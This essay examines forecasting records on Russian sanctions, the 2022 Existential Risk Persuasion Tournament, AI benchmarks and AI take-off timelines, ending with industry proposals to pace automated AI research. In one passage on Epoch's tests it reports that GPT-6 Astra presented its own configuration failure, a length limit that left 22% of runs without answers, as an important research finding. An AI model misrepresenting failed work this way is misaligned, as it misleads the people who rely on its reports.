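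These figures leave out sanctions that worked as threats. A government that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so the countries that end up under sanctions tend to be stubborn ones. Russia invaded Ukraine despite months of threatened sanctions.

Sanctions that work have usually worked fairly early. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, successful cases lasted about three years on average and failures about eight. Some of this difference arises because the failures include sanctions still in force, such as the American embargo on Cuba. But if the yearly chances of success and of abandonment were constant and the same for every case, sanctions that succeeded and sanctions that were abandoned would last equally long on average. A gap among completed cases would therefore mean either that targets become harder to move as they adapt, or that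 the weaker targets give in first. Either way, sanctions that have already failed for several years are less likely to succeed in the following year than new sanctions are.

Exceptions include South Africa, where white rule ended in 1994 after decades of growing sanctions, and Libya, which gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, more than ten years after the United Nations imposed sanctions on it. Historians still disagree about how much the sanctions contributed in either case.

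### When "not yet" stops being a defence

There is a strong case that the sanctions on Russia failed. Their stated aim was to end the war, but it has lasted nearly five years and Russia can still pay for it. The forecast recession didn't happen, and the general record of sanctions gives little reason to expect a late success.

There is also a reasonable case that sanctions work slowly, because serious enforcement started late, Russia's reserves are running down and investment is falling. The war might be going better for Russia if it could sell its oil at full price and buy Western components freely. If the aim was to weaken the Russian army, a lasting discount on Russian oil is already a partial success.

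Supporters of the second position can too easily defend it whatever happens. Suppose one person thinks that sanctions have a 20% chance each year of making Russia end the war, and another thinks 2%. An observer who gave both estimates even odds in 2022 should have given the 20% estimate only about a 31% chance of being right after four years of war. But its supporters can say that only the years since 2025 should count, because enforcement became serious then. With one year counted, the same observer would still give it 45%. Changing the start date once may be justified, but if supporters do it after every disappointment, no amount of waiting will count as evidence against their view.

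In the summer of 2022, the Bank of Russia concluded that the recession would be milder than it had expected but that the effects of the supply shocks might last longer. It forecast that output would fall by 4–6% in 2022 and by another 1–4% in 2023, then grow by 1.5–2.5% in 2024. Those figures proved wrong when the economy boomed in 2023 and 2024. The stagnation of 2025 and 2026 fits the bank's suggestion of longer-lasting effects better, but it came after the years that the forecast covered.

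A fair test now needs a new forecast that is just as definite. Those who think sanctions work slowly could predict, for example, that by the end of 2028 a shortage of money or technology will force Russia to cut its war spending or accept terms it had refused, even if oil prices and the front line stay roughly where they are. Sceptics would predict that Russia will use up its fund, borrow more, grow by about half a percent a year and keep fighting. If that happens, it should count heavily against the claim that sanctions can end this war, though not against the more modest claim that they weaken Russia's army.

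An end to the war would not by itself settle whether the sanctions worked. If Russia makes peace after an oil price crash or a series of Ukrainian strikes on its refineries, someone using Hufbauer's method might still conclude that the sanctions contributed substantially, while someone using Pape's would probably attribute the peace to force.

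## One tournament, two kinds of error: AI progress came early, green technology late

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the same 169 people answered questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They expected too little progress in AI and too much in green technology. Economists who overestimated the effect of sanctions may also have underestimated other changes, but we can't tell from their forecasts on that one subject.

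The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, organised the tournament. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages between June and October. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups, and everyone argued and forecast again.

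Because participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize for accuracy, the organisers also offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the largest surprises, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For the three AI tests, the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to results like those that occurred. Green hydrogen comes from splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air.

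| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
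| Direct air capture in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The olympiad is a contest for school students, so no AI could officially win a medal. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. The institute counts the event as having happened, though a strict judge might have required an official medal.

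Four surprises in the same direction look damning, but they are not four separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters' probabilities for the AI outcomes add up to 38.9%. If the outcomes were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would get a total that low with a probability of roughly

0.389^4 / 24 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. For the experts, whose total was 98.5%, the figure is 4%. However, the same advances in language models raised all of the scores. If the four outcomes always rose and fell together, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, but the case against the experts is weak.

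The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and air capture. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Why test scores moved faster than plants

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. A company can improve its score without finding customers, often by spending more on computing power. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed, and investment in AI then rose far above its 2022 level.

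The choice of questions also matters. Researchers want AI benchmarks that current systems fail but later ones might pass, because they couldn't measure progress with a test that every system would fail for thirty years. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover tasks on which AI is likely to improve soon. But people ask about air capture because it may be needed to limit climate change, whether or not it is nearly ready.

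A record score also needs only one success. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of reaching olympiad gold in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. This is the reverse of Ford's problem with its driverless taxi, which needed many conditions to hold at once. Laboratories copy each other's methods and share the same obstacles, so the real figure would be lower, but a forecaster who thinks about one typical laboratory will still expect the record too late.

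An air-capture company needs a site, permits, a loan and someone willing to pay for removing carbon dioxide, which most people can emit for free. The world's plants were capturing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, and a forecast of no change would have been right. Much of the expected growth depended on one Texas plant, Stratos, with a planned capacity of up to 500,000 tonnes a year. Its owner aimed to start it in late 2024 but missed that date. Higher interest rates hurt hydrogen projects, which need most of their money before they sell anything.

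Forecasters in an earlier contest made both kinds of error about AI, which suggests that the split isn't simply between AI and climate technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's users had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had no clear bias across all the questions combined. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark measures are very informative about AI, because the computing questions included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

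### Solar power

Solar panels also need sites, finance and customers, yet official projections for them were far too low. In 2010 the main scenario of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected about 180 gigawatts of world solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. From roughly 40 gigawatts in 2010, the scenario implied growth of 11% a year, but actual growth was about 32%.

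The agency does not call its scenarios forecasts, and this one assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had already announced. Some governments, notably China's, later did much more. That excuses part of the error, but the agency repeated it in edition after edition, often assuming that yearly installations would stay roughly level after years of rapid growth.

The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Growth from 40 to 2,000 gigawatts is about 5.6 doublings, which would cut the price by about 72% at that rate. The actual fall was larger. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, whose orders made panels cheaper still. A forecaster who assumed installations would stay level left out this feedback loop.

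A technology that companies have to build can still arrive early, but the size of each unit may matter more than that. Factories make identical solar panels by the million, a household can buy ten, and the electricity flows into a grid that already exists. An air-capture plant is a large project with few earlier plants to learn from, and a hydrogen producer may have to wait for pipelines and for customers to replace their equipment.

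Solar power was once late too. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting hydropower and wood. The actual share was about 6%, and panels supplied almost none of it. Carter's figure was a goal, not a forecast, but anyone who had planned around it would have found solar decades late, even though it later arrived nine years ahead of the 2010 scenario. Green hydrogen could still follow the same path, so its price in 2024 is poor evidence of what it will cost in 2040.

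### Simple rules and the value of averaging

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with the no-change forecast and with a rule that extends the recent trend. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, beat neither.

The participants did know more than the public. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the gap between the middle of the field and the 3rd percentile. But many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities that continued on their existing trends. On such questions, a thoughtful forecaster can do only slightly better than a simple rule, and can do much worse by predicting an unlikely event or a break in the trend.

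A short test also favours the no-change rule. In Tetlock's older study, the nuclear experts after five years had only matched the rule, but after 25 they clearly beat it. The tournament's first results came after less than three years, and the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, whereas the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

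To see where the gain comes from, suppose five people put the chance of an event at 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 65%. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 0.095 | 0.695 |
| Score of the mean forecast (20%) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Score of the median forecast (10%) | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The mean forecast always scores at least as well as individual forecasters do on average, because squaring the errors penalizes large ones heavily. The median can score worse than that. Here it scores very well when the event doesn't happen, because it is unaffected by the one forecast of 65%, and badly when the event does happen. Neither method can correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so averaging could not correct the forecasts about AI.

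### Short-run accuracy and risks to 2100

The organisers hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose views about the distant future to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI.

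Neither side was more accurate in the short run. The correlations between participants' short-run scores and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The main reason may be that the participants most and least concerned about AI expected much the same near future. The tournament's organisers found surprisingly high agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people both expect an AI to score 60% on a test, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100. The participants' scores were also close together and rested on only 38 questions, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

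The AI results give some support to the more worried group, because the experts gave faster progress a higher probability. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that very advanced AI would exist by 2070. By their own reasoning, faster progress should raise their estimate. But people can agree on how fast AI will progress and still disagree about whether humans will keep control of it, and olympiad results provide little evidence about control.

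*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of argument between the experts and superforecasters did not materially change either group's views, despite the incentives. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

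Even the form of the question can change such estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction as about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. People who work with probabilities are probably less sensitive to the format, but the organisers had not tested this. For now, accuracy on questions about the next three years gives little reason to trust someone's estimate for 2100.

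### The panel and the Millennium problems

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel about AI. The panel has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and 60 superforecasters (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts saying 10% or less and another quarter saying at least 50%.

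Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that its researchers were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Pessimists pointed to the slow record of one solution in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, gives about a 20% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. The experts' median was also about 20%, though this may be a coincidence. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

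On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed infinite, which is one of the accepted answers in the official problem statement. Hassabis was almost right about the date, although another company solved the problem.

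The panel's forecasts are not wrong yet, because its question requires the Clay institute to report that someone has found a solution, and a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI. The second condition may cause some argument. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen. But Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, so the dispute over credit doesn't make the solution a purely human one.

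The timing matters more, because the Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that these rules made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible. He put the probability at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

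If the Clay institute waits the full two years, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the experts' 10% forecast will have a good Brier score of 0.01 even though the proof came more than a year before the deadline. If the institute accepts the proof by 2030, the experts' 20% forecast for that year will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36.

The experts' median forecast was clearly too late as a prediction of when the mathematics would be done. If those who said 10% by 2027 meant the proof itself and not the paperwork, their forecast implies a 4–5% chance in the first year, assuming a constant rate. The proof arrived within about a year of the survey, though one such surprise could be bad luck.

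A stricter question on Metaculus (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. By June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. That may look very late after OpenAI's proof, but a forecaster could reasonably have allowed an extra year or two for journal publication.

### Coding tests, task length and taxi rides

The panel's shorter-term forecasts about AI capabilities have also been too low. In late 2025 it predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test drawn from programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%.

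The forecast was too low, but by less than it seems. The test had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two correct answers and 33% meant five. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get at least five right in about 16% of attempts. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would get five or more right is 83%. A forecast of the top score therefore has to account for luck as well as ability.

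The length of software tasks that AI can complete also rose faster than forecasters expected. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

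That result passed the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two, with almost eight months left. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, so the final figure will very probably be higher than all three medians, though only METR's measurements by 31 December will count.

The panel's experts also expected task length to reach eight hours in 2030, and its superforecasters expected this in 2028. METR had earlier found that task length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027. After the 2022 tournament, a forecaster who expects a slowdown should have a specific reason for it, although trends do break, as the spread of electric motors and the growth of Waymo's rides both did.

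The panel's forecast covered only the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The median expert expected a best score of 75% on them by 2030. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier. That score doesn't count under the panel's rule, but a model that can solve the hardest problems should do very well on the easier ones, so the 75% forecast was almost certainly too low.

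The same panel seems to have made the opposite error about driverless taxis. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Murphy and colleagues estimated about 13.6 million such trips a day in 2024. Waymo's 75,000 or so daily rides in September 2026 would be about 0.55% of that, so driverless rides would have to increase roughly thirteenfold by the end of 2027 to match the forecast.

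Mayland predicted 2.2%, after considering what it takes to build the cars and get permission to run them in each city. In the interview, Mayland compares AI capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. To reach even 2.2%, Waymo and its competitors would have to quadruple their rides in about fifteen months. If they only double them each year, the share will be about 1.3%.

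## AI take-off: why its date is so hard to forecast

Forecasters can predict test scores and taxi rides partly by extending a trend. That works badly for AI take-off, because AI would speed up the research that produces better AI, which would speed up the research again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. He thought someone would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century.

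Suppose AI capability doubles in the next 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as capable, then take

12 × (1 − q^10) / (1 − q)

months, or 120 months if q is exactly 1.

| Length of each doubling compared with the one before (q) | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 months | 54 months |
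| 1.0 | 24 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 26 months | 312 months |

The fastest and slowest paths are less than five months apart after two doublings, but more than 21 years apart after ten. Much smaller errors in q also matter, since ten doublings take eight years if q is 0.95 and more than twelve if it is 1.05. Nobody can measure q that precisely from a few early doublings, especially without an agreed unit of capability.

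If q stays at 0.8, the formula allows any number of doublings within 60 months. In reality, a chip shortage or the limits of software would eventually end the acceleration, but nobody knows how far it would go first.

### Ideas, chips and people

The value of q depends partly on how quickly good ideas run out. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Each new doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI does all the research, and does it twice as fast after each doubling, then

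q = 2^(1/r) / 2

When r is 1, the faster research exactly makes up for the harder problems, and q is 1. An r of about 1.5 gives a q of 0.8, and an r of about 0.8 gives a q of 1.2. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value gives a q of about 0.89, which implies acceleration, but the low end of the range implies that progress would soon become very slow.

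This formula assumes that faster researchers get results proportionally faster. But AIs doing research have to test their ideas on chips, and a million of them might have to share the chips that a thousand people used before. The debate over take-off is largely about this problem. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind says there is too little evidence to be confident that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips and data.

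Choosing better experiments would ease the shortage, because researchers would learn more from the same chips. Researchers call this skill "taste", and *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, describes it as a multiplier on computing power.

Work that only people can do also limits the speed. A ten-month project might include two months of such work. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months, and even infinitely fast AI can't finish it in less than two. Cutting the human part from two months to two weeks raises the maximum speed-up from 5 to about 20. The last few tasks that people still do can therefore affect the speed more than all the automation before them.

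AI is already speeding up AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collects the evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). METR, the group that measures task length, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 worth over the summer.

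METR's finding is the most useful of these, since OpenAI's figure measures spending and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading. But a doubling of research speed doesn't show that q is below 1, because the next improvement may need more than twice as much research.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a take-off is AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every mental task, around the end of that year.

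Those dates were earlier than the authors' median forecasts, which makes the scenario hard to score. Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 when the scenario came out. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model behind the dates. One version of it assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do would take 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, how capable AI is today has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the goal is a task that takes a person a working month. An AI that can now do 15-minute tasks would reach the goal in 28 months, and one that can only do 15-second tasks would reach it in 36. If every doubling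 took 4.5 months, they would need 42 and 69 months.

By November 2025 progress had been slower than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo was forecasting a date around 2030. In December the group released a new model that predicted full automation of coding later than the old one had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and suggested that take-off would therefore come between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event due 32 months after the scenario's publication would take 49 months, until May 2029, which matches the later date. The grading is a fair check on the scenario's first year, but 65% is an average of very different measures, and AI companies' revenue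 was ahead of the forecast. It is also weak evidence about the take-off itself, because AI was doing much less of the research in 2025 than it would during a take-off.

A few months later, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, explaining that AI had improved at coding faster than it had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% success, before it can take over coding. After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, he cut his median from three years of human work to one. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the rate METR reported earlier, that change alone brings the date forward by eleven months.

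Even the lower requirement, a working year of 2,000 hours, is 9.3 doublings away from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May 2026. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take until late 2031. Anyone who expects full automation of coding in 2027 must therefore think the doublings will come much faster, or that this test understates what AI can do.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a different measure, called coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the update says employees probably exaggerate. Kokotajlo assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 corresponds to full automation. Starting from 4, full automation would take about 13 months. It would take 25 months if the real uplift was only 2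 and full automation corresponds to an uplift of 32, as in the group's full model.

By late November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. In less than two years, his forecast had moved about two years later and then back again. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but when the revisions are as long as the forecast horizon, nobody should plan around the current date as if it were precise.

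### Choosing experiments and finishing the job

The strongest new evidence for an early take-off comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI chooses experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Either the AI or an expert designed each experiment and interpreted the result, and the same AI coding agent ran the experiments in both cases. The AI and the experts each had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

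Each AI model's score measured how much chip time it saved. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

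The quality of the models' final results, by contrast, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change of pace. Both trends can be true because researchers make slow progress late in a run, so a model that ends up only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final result many hours earlier. The three-month trend also covers less than a year, and a short period of fast growth can be a poor guide to the next decade, as the early spread of electric motors showed.

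When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better taste alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real laboratories as on their problems.

That assumption is doubtful because real laboratories use far more chips, run many experiments at once and often lack a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' scores fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also did not test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving.

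They also had a model label 540 of the AI solutions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' solutions had one either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. AI can evidently beat good researchers without much invention, at least over 40 hours of chip time, but a take-off lasting many doublings might need more invention.

Other tests of taste are less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared the research they proposed with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. In a test by Anthropic, AI was worse than human researchers at predicting which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. However, both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a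 good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

The strongest evidence for a later date comes from testing AI models on ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met that standard on any task. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65% of the requirements and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 satisfied 82%.

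*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had described typical failures a month earlier. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch's result depends partly on how it chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain, no matter how many jobs it takes over.

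Partial scores can also hide how close AI is to finishing a task. Suppose acceptable work must meet 20 independent requirements. An AI that meets each one 82% of the time will produce acceptable work 2% of the time. At 97%, it will do so 54% of the time. An office that tested AI every few months might see almost no usable work for years and then a great deal within a single year.

The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible, because AI is much better at work that can be scored quickly and reliably. The dispute is over whether AI research is that kind of work. Patel thinks it resembles the mathematics that AI has recently done so well. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, and it can find out by trying the method. This argument is good for small experiments but weaker for choosing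 which large training run to pay for, since a company can try only a few of those.

### Dates from 2027 to the next century

Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, including the proof that solved a Millennium Prize problem in September.

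Patel does not think current AI can do most office jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who sees no such progress at their own job, and agrees that current models are less productive because they learn poorly. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other work, and on automated research then fixing such weaknesses.

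Erdil agrees that AI could change the world soon but doubts the feedback loop. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, and he gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI research is fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
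| Patel, November 2026 | AI equals the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | General AI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates suggest. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031 if the feedback loop works, and at any time between 2035 and 2075 if it doesn't. A forecaster who raises the loop's chance of working from 45% to 55% would then move their median date from 2038 to 2030. That a small change of opinion can move the date so much helps explain how Patel and Kokotajlo could shift theirs so far within a year.

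The Forecasting Research Institute got the expert panel's date by asking when most of its panellists would agree that general AI exists. To count, the AI must be available for anyone to buy, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and be able to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

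Multiplying by 80% to account for the "if" gives about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is probably in the late 2050s rather than 2050. The panel answered months before the September proof, and it had already underestimated AI on several shorter-term questions. Both are reasons to expect an earlier date, though neither supports a particular year.

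Definitions can move the forecast date even further. According to Lawfare, AI researchers in an earlier survey gave even odds of automating complex mental work such as AI research by 2060, but put the automation of all labour in the 2100s. In the same survey, from 2023, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two answers should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

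### Few precedents

Forecasters have no base rate for AI take-off because no earlier technology has taken over its own research. Computers are a partial precedent, since they have helped engineers design better computers since the 1950s, but people still chose the designs and ran the factories. Even with that help, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

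That 18-fold increase, often cited as evidence that ideas are running out, is only about four doublings of effort, and in that time the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5 in the earlier formula, so chips would have improved at an accelerating rate if they could have done all the research themselves. This doesn't show that r is also about 5 for AI software, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good at research.

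The record of past forecasts is almost as short. Good's forecast was wrong. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast is still open. Two well-known predictions are too few to show whether such dates tend to be too early, and they are no guide to how well people forecast with modern evidence.

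Broader comparisons conflict. Driverless cars suggest that rare failures will delay AI that works without supervision, but AI benchmarks suggest that experts expect progress to come later than it does. Someone who already believes in an early or late take-off can easily find a precedent for it.

### Delaying take-off on purpose

The companies that would start a take-off can also postpone it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research. It warns that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with AI's capabilities.

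On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its two milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

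| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the take-off | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

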